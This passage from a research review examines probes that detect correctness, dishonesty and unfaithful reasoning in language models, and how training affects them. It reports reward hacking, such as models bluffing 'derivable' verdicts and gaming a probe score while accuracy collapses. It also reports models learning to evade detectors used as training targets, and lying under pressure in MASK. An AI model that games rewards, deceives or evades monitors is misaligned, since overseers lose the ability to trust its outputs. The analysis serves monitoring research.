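The paper's repair method gives some further evidence. It restores the weights that matter most for honesty to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them slightly, changing about 20% of the model's parameters. Before the repair, the model's refusal rate was 31.1 points higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, averaged over five test sets. The repair widened this gap to 42.6 points.

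On FalseQA, though, the gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points while the F1 score for refusals rose from 56.5 to 68.3. If half the questions are unanswerable, these figures imply the following refusal rates.

| FalseQA | Refuses unanswerable | Refuses answerable | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 50% | 26% | 0.62 |
| After the repair | 89% | 71% | 0.66 |

On the one dataset that has both probe and behavioral results, the repair seems mostly to have moved the threshold. This is compatible with the claim that the information survived, but the model's refusals reflected that information hardly any better than before.

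### Realigning the activations

Refitting a correctness probe requires new forced answers and new gold labels. Realignment avoids both by running the same unlabeled prompts through the original and trained models, fitting a map from each new activation to the matching old one, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the probe uses only the first, so w = (1, 0). Training rotates every activation 90° counterclockwise, so one question's activation moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and its frozen-probe score falls from 2 to −1. Mapping (u, v) to (v, −u) reverses the rotation, which returns the activation to (2, 1) and the score to 2.

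Duan tried this in 216 cells. In 105 of them the frozen probe needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. To count as repaired, a probe only had to recover half its lost AUROC or reach an AUROC above 0.70, but the recovery was often nearly complete. For personal information, the most fragile property, the best realigned AUROC was between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt with itself.

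Unlike Duan's properties, such as whether a prompt contains personal information, whether a question is answered correctly depends on the model. Realignment moves a question's activation toward the one it had in the original model, so the frozen probe may predict whether the original model would have been right. If training has taught the model the answer, the probe could still flag the question as a likely error. Realignment needs no labels, but checking whether it works for a correctness probe requires new labels.

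### Rewards for bluffing and for abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov provide the clearest case of a probe whose ranking stays stable while its scores shift. Their models judge whether a statement follows from given rules. A model receives a reward b for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It receives a reward r for answering "underivable" only if it also gives a correct list of everything that does follow from the rules.

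On an underivable statement, the model can therefore bluff and always earn b, or try to justify the honest verdict. If it produces a correct list with probability p, the honest attempt earns pr on average. The reinforcement-learning method samples n replies to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of them bluff, the expected advantages over that average are

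bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

honest attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

Bluffing becomes more common when b is larger than pr, and honesty becomes more common when pr is larger. With p = 0.77, b = 0.6 and a payoff of r = 0.621, an honest attempt was worth 0.48 on average, and all three runs ended with no honest verdicts on underivable statements. With r = 0.831 instead, an honest attempt was worth 0.64, and two runs ended 94% and 96% honest.

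The comparison is only approximate, for two reasons. Early in training, the model also earns reward for giving the verdict "derivable" on derivable statements, which pulls it toward bluffing elsewhere. The probability p can also rise with practice. With pr at 95% of b, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs but recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model had become better at producing correct lists. In four control runs, the model received r at random with the same initial probability, whether or not its list was correct, and honesty collapsed in all four. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and those attempts getting better.

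In the abstention experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems and received 1 for a right answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering scores p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is better than abstaining only if λ is below p/(1 − p). The model's initial accuracy when answering was 0.701, so the critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

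| Penalty, as a multiple of 2.34 | Abstention rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 6% |
| 4 | at least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. After training with the largest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it kept answering because its accuracy rose above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, but on only 1% of the others. The payoffs can thus make a model abstain on almost every problem, regardless of how well it can tell its right answers from its errors.

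### When the ranking holds but the scores move

The probe experiments use the derivability task, not the abstention one. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe for derivability at the last token of the prompt, and it was 99% accurate there on the simpler version of the task. They kept this probe frozen and also refitted a probe to each trained model. The table shows five of the runs. The first column gives pr as a multiple of b, with p measured before training.

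| pr/b | Honest verdicts on underivable statements | Refitted probe: accuracy | Frozen probe: accuracy at old threshold | Frozen probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.976 |
| 0.93 | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

In the first row, the probe still ranks statements well, although its accuracy at the old threshold is near the 50% expected from guessing. In the ten collapsed runs, the average score for underivable statements was between +2 and +13, above the old threshold of zero, compared with between −9 and −18 in the runs that ended honest. Derivable statements in the collapsed runs still scored higher, averaging between +22 and +27, so a threshold of about 17 would lie between the two averages in all ten.

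The frozen probe's AUROC is better evidence that the old distinction survived than a refitted probe's would be, because the researchers fixed the frozen probe's direction before the collapse. In this special case, the frozen probe also predicts the collapsed model's errors about as well as it predicts derivability, because a model that always replies "derivable" is right exactly when the statement is derivable.

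The scores may have shifted because the probe learned a mixture of the truth and the model's upcoming verdict. The two nearly always matched before training, and the probe was fitted at the point just before the verdict. After the collapse, the model is about to say "derivable" to everything, and the scores have moved in that direction. If so, the remaining gap between the groups reflects the truth. The experiment doesn't separate these two components directly.

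Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in probes that detect harmful prompts. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, they fine-tuned six models until the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Frozen probes kept an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 in 72 tests, but their accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of those tests.

Recalibration can repair a shift of this kind. The simplest way is to score some fresh, labeled answers with the frozen probe and choose a new threshold. To also recover probabilities, one can fit σ(a·s + c), where s is the frozen probe's raw score. Fitting only a and c takes far fewer labels than refitting thousands of weights. If a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so recalibration can't repair a poor ranking.

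The calibration data need to include both groups. Lee and colleagues set new thresholds from harmless prompts alone, which don't show where the other group's scores now lie, and the resulting accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Calibrating a correctness probe only on questions that the trained model gets right would have the same weakness.

### Decodable answers and output scores

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares the two probes during reinforcement learning on code. The prompt gives several pairs of names and tasks, adds distracting text, and asks which task belongs to one of the names. A probe predicts the right task from the activation at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when the probe was frozen, and to 0.792 when it was refitted at each checkpoint.

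These losses can't be cleanly separated into drift and missing information, because a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly or do worse because the new data are harder to fit. Even the refitted probe's decline is uncertain, since another analysis in the paper found no clear trend in refitted accuracy during reinforcement learning on code, while the model's own accuracy with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510.

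The paper also shows, contrary to a common inference, that when a probe finds the right answer in the activations and the model still answers wrongly, the information may have reached the output. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation R equal Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, so it always picks answer 0, even though the score for answer 1 depends on Z.

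| Right answer | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

A probe on the activation identifies the right answer whenever the model makes an error, but so does the second output score, which is −1 when the right answer is 1 and −2 when it is 0. The output scores therefore contain the information, and it is lost only when the highest score is chosen as the answer.

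In general, if S is the set of output scores and Ẑ is the model's answer,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains once R is known. In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answers concerns the first and last quantities. To find out whether information is missing from the output scores, researchers have to compare the first two.

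The paper tried this with the language model Pythia-1.4B by fitting one classifier to the final activation and another to the model's output scores for the 25 candidate tasks. On 193 questions the fully trained model got wrong, the activation gave no detectable advantage over the output scores. Log loss was 0.007 lower with the output scores, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher. This is a weak test because the two classifiers were right on only 14% and 18% of the errors, and choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would give 17%.

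The same distinction applies to abstention. Suppose a trained model answers too many questions it gets wrong, while a refitted probe predicts those errors well. The probability the model assigns to "I don't know" may already rank the questions as well as the probe does. If so, the model needs only a different threshold, like the small logic model that replied YES to everything.

### What a refitted probe may be reading

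A refitted probe may pick up a pattern that has no effect on whether the model abstains. To find out whether the model uses that pattern, researchers need to intervene on the activations or test the model's behavior separately.

After abstention training, the probe may also detect that the model is about to abstain, because activations at the last token of a question can predict that the response will start with "I don't know". If the model abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong, a probe can predict errors from this signal alone.

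For example, suppose a refitted probe for Model A from the first section detected only the model's decision to abstain. Its AUROC would be 0.83, the same as that of the abstentions themselves. That is higher than many real correctness probes reach, but the probe would add no information beyond the model's observable behavior.

One check is to compute the AUROC separately for answered questions and for abstentions. A probe that detects only whether the model plans to answer gives every question in a group the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 within each group. A higher AUROC within the groups means the probe detects something beyond the decision, though this could be how close the model came to making the other choice.

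Researchers can test that possibility against a baseline built from the model's own output scores. For each question, they record the probability of "I don't know" and the average probability of the words in the forced answer, then fit a small classifier to these numbers with the same gold labels and split. If the refitted probe does no better than this classifier, it provides no evidence of knowledge hidden from the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found this pattern in six models that tracked a variable through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate, but it did not beat the model's own output scores in any of the six.

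Researchers can test the fitting procedure by shuffling the correctness labels and refitting the probe. Its AUROC on held-out questions should then be about 0.5. Nabi obtained 0.48. A much higher value would point to a fault, such as the same questions appearing in both the training and held-out sets. This control can't detect whether a probe relies on a real but irrelevant correlate of correctness, such as the wording of the question, because shuffling removes that correlation too.

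It also helps to apply the same procedure to a model that never had the training in question. Lee and colleagues did this with three models that had not yet learned to refuse harmful requests. Their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the versions trained to refuse. Most of what the probes detected was therefore present before that training. For abstention, the comparison model is the original, and only a rise above the AUROC of a probe refitted on it could count as a gain in decodable information.

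Reading activations at an earlier token makes it harder for the probe to detect the model's plan to abstain. In a standard language model, an activation depends only on the text up to that token, so an activation at the end of the question can't reflect a later instruction that permits abstention. A model that has learned to abstain under any prompt may still form a plan at the end of the question, so a second reading should come from an earlier token, such as the name of the person or place in the question.

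The comparison has to use the same token in both models, because earlier tokens usually carry less information regardless of training. If the refitted AUROC rises at the last token but not at the earlier one, a plan to abstain becomes a more likely explanation for the rise. But the same pattern could appear if the model assesses what it knows only after reading the whole question.

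## When the probe itself is the training target

In Countdown, rewarding the probe score drove it almost to its maximum while accuracy collapsed, but training on a probe doesn't always have that result. Three studies from 2026 trained language models on a probe's output and then measured the models' behavior by other means. Prasad and colleagues rewarded a model for correcting or retracting its own false claims. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model so that probes for dishonesty would stop firing on what it wrote. *Drop the Act* (Parekh, 2026) used a probe to filter out reasoning that continues after the model has found the answer. Other researchers have found that training on a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of behaving better, so each study's most important result is the one that doesn't rely on the probe.

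| Study | What the probe predicts | Whose activations it reads | Updated in training? | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Whether a correction or retraction deals with a false claim | A frozen copy of the original model | No | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 10% fewer false claims from the model alone, 58% fewer with monitoring |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Whether a text is dishonest | The model in training | Yes, after each step | MASK, a test of honesty under pressure | Honesty rose from 47% to between 63% and 75% |
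| Parekh | Whether a reasoning step comes after the answer is found | A frozen copy of the original model | No | A language-model judge with no access to the probe | Reasoning judged faithful rose from 49% to 73% |

### Whose activations the probe reads

The probe's weights and the model whose activations it reads can both stay frozen during training. Let y be a text, h₀(y) the original model's activations on it, and h_θ(y) those of the model in training. A probe f that reads the model in training gives the score f(h_θ(y)), which can change even if the text doesn't. Prasad and colleagues instead pass each text through a frozen copy of the original model and use f(h₀(y)). This score depends only on the text, so the model can't raise it by shifting its activations.

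The model can still raise the score by using wording that the probe overrates. A fixed probe on a fixed model always gives the same text the same score, so such wording stays overrated throughout training. To limit this, Prasad and colleagues cap the probe's reward at 0.95, penalize the model for moving far from its earlier word choices, and have the original model check that each reply is readable and specific.

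*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which rewards a model for the training tasks it writes, also applies its probe to the activations of a frozen copy, to rule out gains from shifted activations. It adds that even an accurate, well-calibrated probe can be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to every task the model currently writes, because reinforcement learning then has almost no differences in reward to learn from. The paper therefore measures how much the reward varies across the original model's output.

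The route to a higher score also depends on which tokens the probe reads.

| The probe reads | Can shifted activations raise the score? | Can different wording raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, question only | No | No |
| Frozen copy, question and answer | No | Yes |
| Model in training, question only | Yes | No |
| Model in training, question and answer | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, each question's score stays the same throughout training, so rewarding the model for abstaining on low-scoring questions amounts to training on fixed labels, as GeoDe does. The rewards in the three studies all depend on text the model writes, so none of them is fixed in this way.

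The training method matters too. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely without calculating how a change in the activations would alter the score. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the probe score is part of the loss, so each update pushes the activations directly toward a better score.

### Correcting and retracting false claims

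Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on questions that call for long factual answers. One probe locates the claims in an answer and a second predicts whether each is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes predict whether a correction or retraction is good, and their scores are the reward. All four probes are small attention networks, not linear classifiers.

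The labels for fitting these probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini itself as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The 58% reduction comes from the whole system, in which the probes flag claims as the model writes and the model's corrections and retractions go into the text. The table's figures for false claims per response are calculated from the published rates for 999 held-out prompts, averaged over three seeds. The last row uses the best of 32 sampled corrections or retractions for each flagged claim.

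| | False claims written | False claims repaired | True claims wrongly changed | Net false claims | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with monitoring | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with monitoring | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

More than half of the 58% is available without any training. The 10% is the cleanest measure of a change in the model. It is a side effect, because the reward applied only to corrections and retractions, not to the first draft. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per response and the original model 63.6, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the 10%.

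Training improved the behavior it rewarded. The model successfully corrected or retracted 52% of correctly flagged false claims, up from 17%. This is the opposite of the Countdown result. The quality of the signal seems to matter. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written judgments as the reward, and the model hallucinated more, which they attribute to the judge's poor discrimination.

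Retracting a claim is close to abstaining, but the trained model has not learned which claims to retract. When the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept the claim 37% of the time and the trained model about 0.1%. The reward explains this, because keeping a claim always earns zero, while any readable, specific correction or retraction earns something, even with a very low probe score. The reward probes were also trained only on repairs of false claims, so their training data included no retractions of true claims.

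The original model was hardly better at this choice. In the data for fitting the probes, it maintained 39% of the false claims put to it, about the same as its rate for true claims that were wrongly flagged, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of claims differ. After training, whether the model backs down depends almost entirely on the probe that flags claims. In about 3% of monitored responses, a mistaken correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one of these, the model denied knowing the real Supreme Court case that the question was about.

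### How independent the grading was

Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels. Because the grading used web search and not the probe scores or Gemma's activations, it would have exposed a collapse like the one in Countdown. But if Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes learn to accept it too, and the final grading misses the error.

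The 10% reduction is a difference of 1.8 claims per response, out of more than 60. If training had replaced two false claims per response that Gemini catches with two that it misses, the measured improvement would be about the same. The 58% is harder to explain this way because it would take about ten such replacements. Prasad and colleagues also audited labels by hand, but a second grader from another developer, or blind human grading of both models' answers, would be a stronger check.

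Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained model's own activations. The best-of-32 success rate was 55% whether the probes were applied to the trained model or the frozen copy. They take this as evidence that training left the relevant representations intact.

This test is not very sensitive to damage. Choosing among 32 attempts raised the original model's success rate from 17% to 31%, but the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. Even a probe that ranked the trained model's attempts at random might therefore have lowered the success rate by only about three points. Some of that three-point gain may not come from the probes, since a majority vote among the attempts decides whether to correct or retract. Measuring the reward probes' AUROC on the trained model's attempts, with fresh labels, would be more informative.

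The probe that flags false claims is a better check for drift, although it was not a training target. Its threshold stayed fixed, and in the final tests it used the activations of whichever model was writing. It caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's, with 1.2 and 1.3 false alarms per response, respectively.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* puts the probe score directly into the loss. For each token the model writes, the probe computes a score z from the activation, and z above zero means "undesired", which is either harmful or dishonest. With a single probe, the loss is

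L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the sum being averaged, one with z = −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with z = −1.5 adds nothing. The penalty is zero once z falls to −1, so it doesn't push z any lower. The KL term measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. Some versions use several probes at the same layer and flag a token if any of them fires. The loss then adds up their penalties.

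The study compares frozen probes with updated probes, which continue fitting from their current weights after every change to the model, and retrained probes, which start from scratch each time. All three read the model being trained, unlike the frozen probes of Prasad and colleagues.

The comparison covers only harmfulness, in two models that readily comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average harmfulness of their replies to 40 held-out requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

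| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models stayed harmful. Updating or retraining the probes made a large difference in all four rows, though neither method was consistently better. The directions of the updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so a direction fitted at the start soon became a poor target.

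A fresh linear probe fitted after training had almost the same AUROC whether or not the training had worked. When the loss included one linear probe, the fresh probe's AUROC for Llama was 0.90 in all three regimes, compared with 0.89 before training. In the earlier outcome table's terms, the fresh probe held in every case, and only the models' behavior showed which ones had changed.

A model can also score low on harmfulness without having learned to refuse. At the selected checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies, and many replies were broken text. The loss penalizes what the probe detects but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A model trained this way on a correctness probe might produce vague or garbled answers where "I don't know" would be right.

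### Honesty under pressure

For honesty, the study trained Qwen3-14B with updated probes only. The probes came from part of the Liars' Bench collection, a set of honest texts and texts written under instructions to deceive. In MASK, the independent measure, the model first answers a neutral question to establish what it believes. It then faces pressure to say otherwise, such as a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. DeepSeek v4 Flash grades the replies, and the honesty score is the share of prompts on which the reply under pressure doesn't contradict the stated belief.

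| Detector used in training | MASK honesty | Fresh probe's AUROC on Liars' Bench | Fresh probe's AUROC on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 16 non-linear probes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 | – | – |

This check is more independent than the one in the hallucination study, because neither the prompts nor the grader supplied the probes' labels. The replies also stayed coherent, which matters because evasive replies count as honest under this definition. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original model's.

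The size of the gain is less certain. The study used only 100 MASK prompts, both to measure honesty and to choose the best of up to 30 checkpoints in each run. If 30 checkpoints all had a true honesty of 0.47 and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 0.57 on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since the checkpoints share prompts and resemble one another. Luck may still explain some of the rise to 0.63, but 0.70 and 0.75 are harder to explain that way. Without a frozen-probe run for honesty, it is also unclear whether the probe needed updating.

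The fresh probes' scores of 0.98 and 0.99 support the claim in the paper's title, but only for data like that used to fit them. On MASK, where the study measured the improvement, a fresh probe was a mediocre detector both before and after training, and the small declines in its scores are within sampling error for 100 examples of each kind. The Liars' Bench test uses texts from the dataset rather than the trained model's own replies, so it doesn't show whether a probe could detect the trained model's remaining lies.

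### An unchanged AUROC of 1.000

Parekh trained reasoning models to stop once they have the answer. To label a chain of reasoning, the method interrupts it after each step and forces an answer. The first step where the forced answer is right is the commitment point, and every later step counts as "performative". If a chain has T steps and reaches the right answer at step c, its performativity is (T − c)/(T − 1). One chain in the paper has 11 steps and reaches the answer at step 5, so its performativity is 0.6. A chain that never reaches the right answer gets 0.

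During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model reads each chain and the probe scores its steps. If the average score reaches a threshold, that chain contributes nothing to the update. Because the probe only filters chains and the main reward comes from checking the answer, the model gains nothing by lowering a score that is already below the threshold.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training, while average performativity fell. Parekh takes this as evidence that the model dropped the unnecessary steps rather than learning to hide them.

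The AUROC can't detect hiding in the trained model's activations, because the probe never reads them. It can only show whether the model found wording that misleads the probe, and even then it can miss scores that fall below the filter's threshold (0.2 on LiveCodeBench). For example, if every performative chain scores between 0.12 and 0.18 after training and every other chain scores below 0.10, the AUROC is 1.000, but the filter lets every performative chain through.

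The labels also mean that a probe could get a near-perfect AUROC without being able to recognize superfluous reasoning. Only about a fifth of the final answers on LiveCodeBench were right, so most chains probably never reached a right answer and count as non-performative by definition. If 80 of 100 chains never reach the right answer, 15 reach it and carry on, and 5 reach it and stop, a probe that detects only whether the model has found the answer gives the same high score to the last 20. It ranks the 15 performative chains above 80 of the 85 non-performative ones and level with the other 5, for an AUROC of (80 + 2.5)/85, or 0.97.

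The same probe's AUROC was lower, at 0.928, on held-out data when Parekh first fitted it. The audit may be easier because it ranks whole chains, whereas the original labels apply to single steps. Counts of performative and other chains at each stage would help, as would an AUROC for only the chains that reached the right answer. Parekh reports that the improvement holds among correct answers on two other test sets, but performativity on those sets was already below 0.02 before the filter.

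The other checks are more convincing. A language-model judge that saw neither the probe scores nor the labels rated 49% of chains faithful after ordinary reinforcement learning (95% interval 39–59%) and 73% with the filter (64–81%). The filter cut performativity from 0.267 to 0.076 as measured by the frozen probe, and a new probe fitted on the trained model gave similar values, 0.290 and 0.069. Each condition had only one training run, and the effect on accuracy is unclear. The highest accuracy during training was 37% with the filter and 30% without it, but final accuracy was 18.3% with the filter and 21.4% without it.

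### Applying the results to abstention

Detectors of dishonesty and of unfaithful reasoning are not correctness probes, because a model can sincerely give a wrong answer or reach one through reasoning it really used. Any conclusion about abstention drawn from these two studies is therefore an inference. The hallucination study is closer because its labels mark whether claims are true, but its reward probes grade repairs to flagged claims and don't predict whether an answer will be right.

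Updating a correctness probe would also take more work than updating the honesty study's probes. That study could refit its probes on the same labeled texts after every step, because a deceptive text stays deceptive when the model changes. A correctness probe would need new forced answers and new gold labels each time. Researchers who can grade answers that often could reward correct answers and well-placed abstentions directly, as KARL does, and would have less need for a probe.

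Reading a frozen copy avoids that expense, but as with realignment, the score may reflect what the original model knew. A low score could train the model to abstain on a question it has just learned to answer. To find such cases, researchers can assign fresh gold labels to forced answers and look for low scores from the frozen copy on questions the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right.

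## What a correctness signal may be tracking instead

Fresh gold labels can show that a score predicts which answers are right, but not what the score depends on. In Countdown, the probe apparently responded partly to style, which became visible only when training made the style extreme. On factual questions, a score can track how consistently the model gives the same answer, the question's topic, or whether its subject is familiar. These usually correlate with correctness, so testing on questions like those used for fitting won't reveal the difference. Revealing it requires questions where that correlation fails.

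| What the score may follow | Why it usually predicts correctness | Questions that separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the model's answers | Models tend to repeat right answers more than wrong ones | Those the model gets wrong in the same way every time |
| Topic or wording of the question | Some topics are harder than others | Equally hard-looking questions, or a new dataset |
| Recall of facts about the subject | Models know more about famous subjects | Those about famous subjects that the model gets wrong |
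| The model's own judgment of its answer | The judgment is usually right | Right answers the model rejects and wrong ones it endorses |

### Consistency and accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They used five dataset variants: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and generated arithmetic problems, each in 4-option and 10-option versions, and MedMCQA (medical questions) with 4 options. The training and test questions came from different topics. For example, models trained on anatomy, surgery and other medical topics were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

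With fixed options, accuracy and consistency both follow from the probabilities p₁, …, p_M that the model assigns to the M options:

accuracy = p(correct option)

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is largest when all options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 for a model that picks at random and 1 for a model that always picks the same option, whether or not that option is right. In this example, option A is correct.

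| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Yax and colleagues added LoRA weights to a copy of each model and a linear probe to its last layer, then trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. Unlike training an ordinary correctness probe, this also changes the activations that the probe reads, and it leaves the copy unable to answer questions.

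Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. On the test topics, these estimates had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy, while the trained probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. But we can't attribute the whole rise to training, because the first figure comes from verbal reports and the second from a probe. A linear probe fitted to the unmodified model would be a closer baseline, and the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that its correlation would be much higher than 0.04.

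It is more revealing to compare how closely the trained confidence follows each of the two quantities it might be tracking. The table gives both correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on test topics with four options.

| Dataset and probe position | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, last layer | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| MedMCQA, middle layer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
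| Arithmetic, middle layer | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On MedMCQA, the last-layer probe's confidence was about right for questions the model nearly always answered correctly, but far too high for many questions with an accuracy near zero. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model's accuracy often did. Across the ten models, probe confidence correlated less with accuracy than with consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, by 0.12 on average, but more with accuracy on arithmetic, by 0.27 on average.

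Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how similar the test is to the training data. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training topics included one-digit addition and harder multiplication. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence followed consistency more closely. In models trained on those two datasets, confidence followed consistency on every test, including arithmetic, so arithmetic itself doesn't explain the reversal.

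On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence followed consistency early in training. It later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on held-out topics, which a test on the training questions alone would have missed.

The last layer's output determines the option probabilities, so a probe there might measure consistency almost directly. The middle-layer probe, a control for this, still followed consistency on MedMCQA, but on arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

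Confidence can correlate more strongly with consistency than with accuracy and still carry information about accuracy that consistency doesn't. In linear terms, this is true of the MedMCQA confidence if the correlation between accuracy and consistency is below 0.81/0.94, or 0.86. Questions that the model always gets wrong allow a more direct test.

### Questions the model always gets wrong

Suppose a model is always right on 500 of 1,000 questions and repeats a single wrong answer to each of another 100. On the remaining 400, its answers vary, and when it must give one answer, it is right on 100 and wrong on 300. A score that is high for the 600 consistent questions and low for the rest has an AUROC of 0.79, as good as many real correctness probes. If the model abstains wherever the score is low, its accuracy when answering rises from 60% to 83%. But it gives all 100 of the repeated wrong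 answers, and on the 600 consistent questions the score's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The test is to sample many forced answers to each question, keep the questions on which all the samples agree, and compute the AUROC on those alone. With 500 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless score can differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 by chance. If each question has only 15 samples, an answer that the model gives 90% of the time will still appear in every sample about a fifth of the time, so the test will keep some questions that the model answers less consistently.

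In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four models. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which none was. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

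| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe fitted on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe fitted on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy can score below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples, while the self-consistent errors by definition don't. Leaving out the right answers that vary would bring the score to about 0.5.

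The probes did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. So the activations contain some information about correctness besides consistency, and part of it carries over between datasets. Yax and colleagues suggest that confident errors may be undetectable from a model's internal states, but given these results, that is too pessimistic as a general claim.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues read activations after the model has answered, while Yax and colleagues read them before. Tan and colleagues also fitted separate probes to the self-consistent errors, so a probe could succeed only by using something other than consistency. A probe fitted to an ordinary mix of errors can separate most of the examples by consistency alone, so it is less likely to pick up another signal.

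### What the question gives away

A classifier that sees only the text of the question can also predict errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares its probes with four such baselines. The first uses the words, and the second uses measured features such as length and the year mentioned. The third adds the subject area to those features, and the fourth also adds a human label for expected difficulty. The paper credits a probe only with the accuracy it adds to the best of the four.

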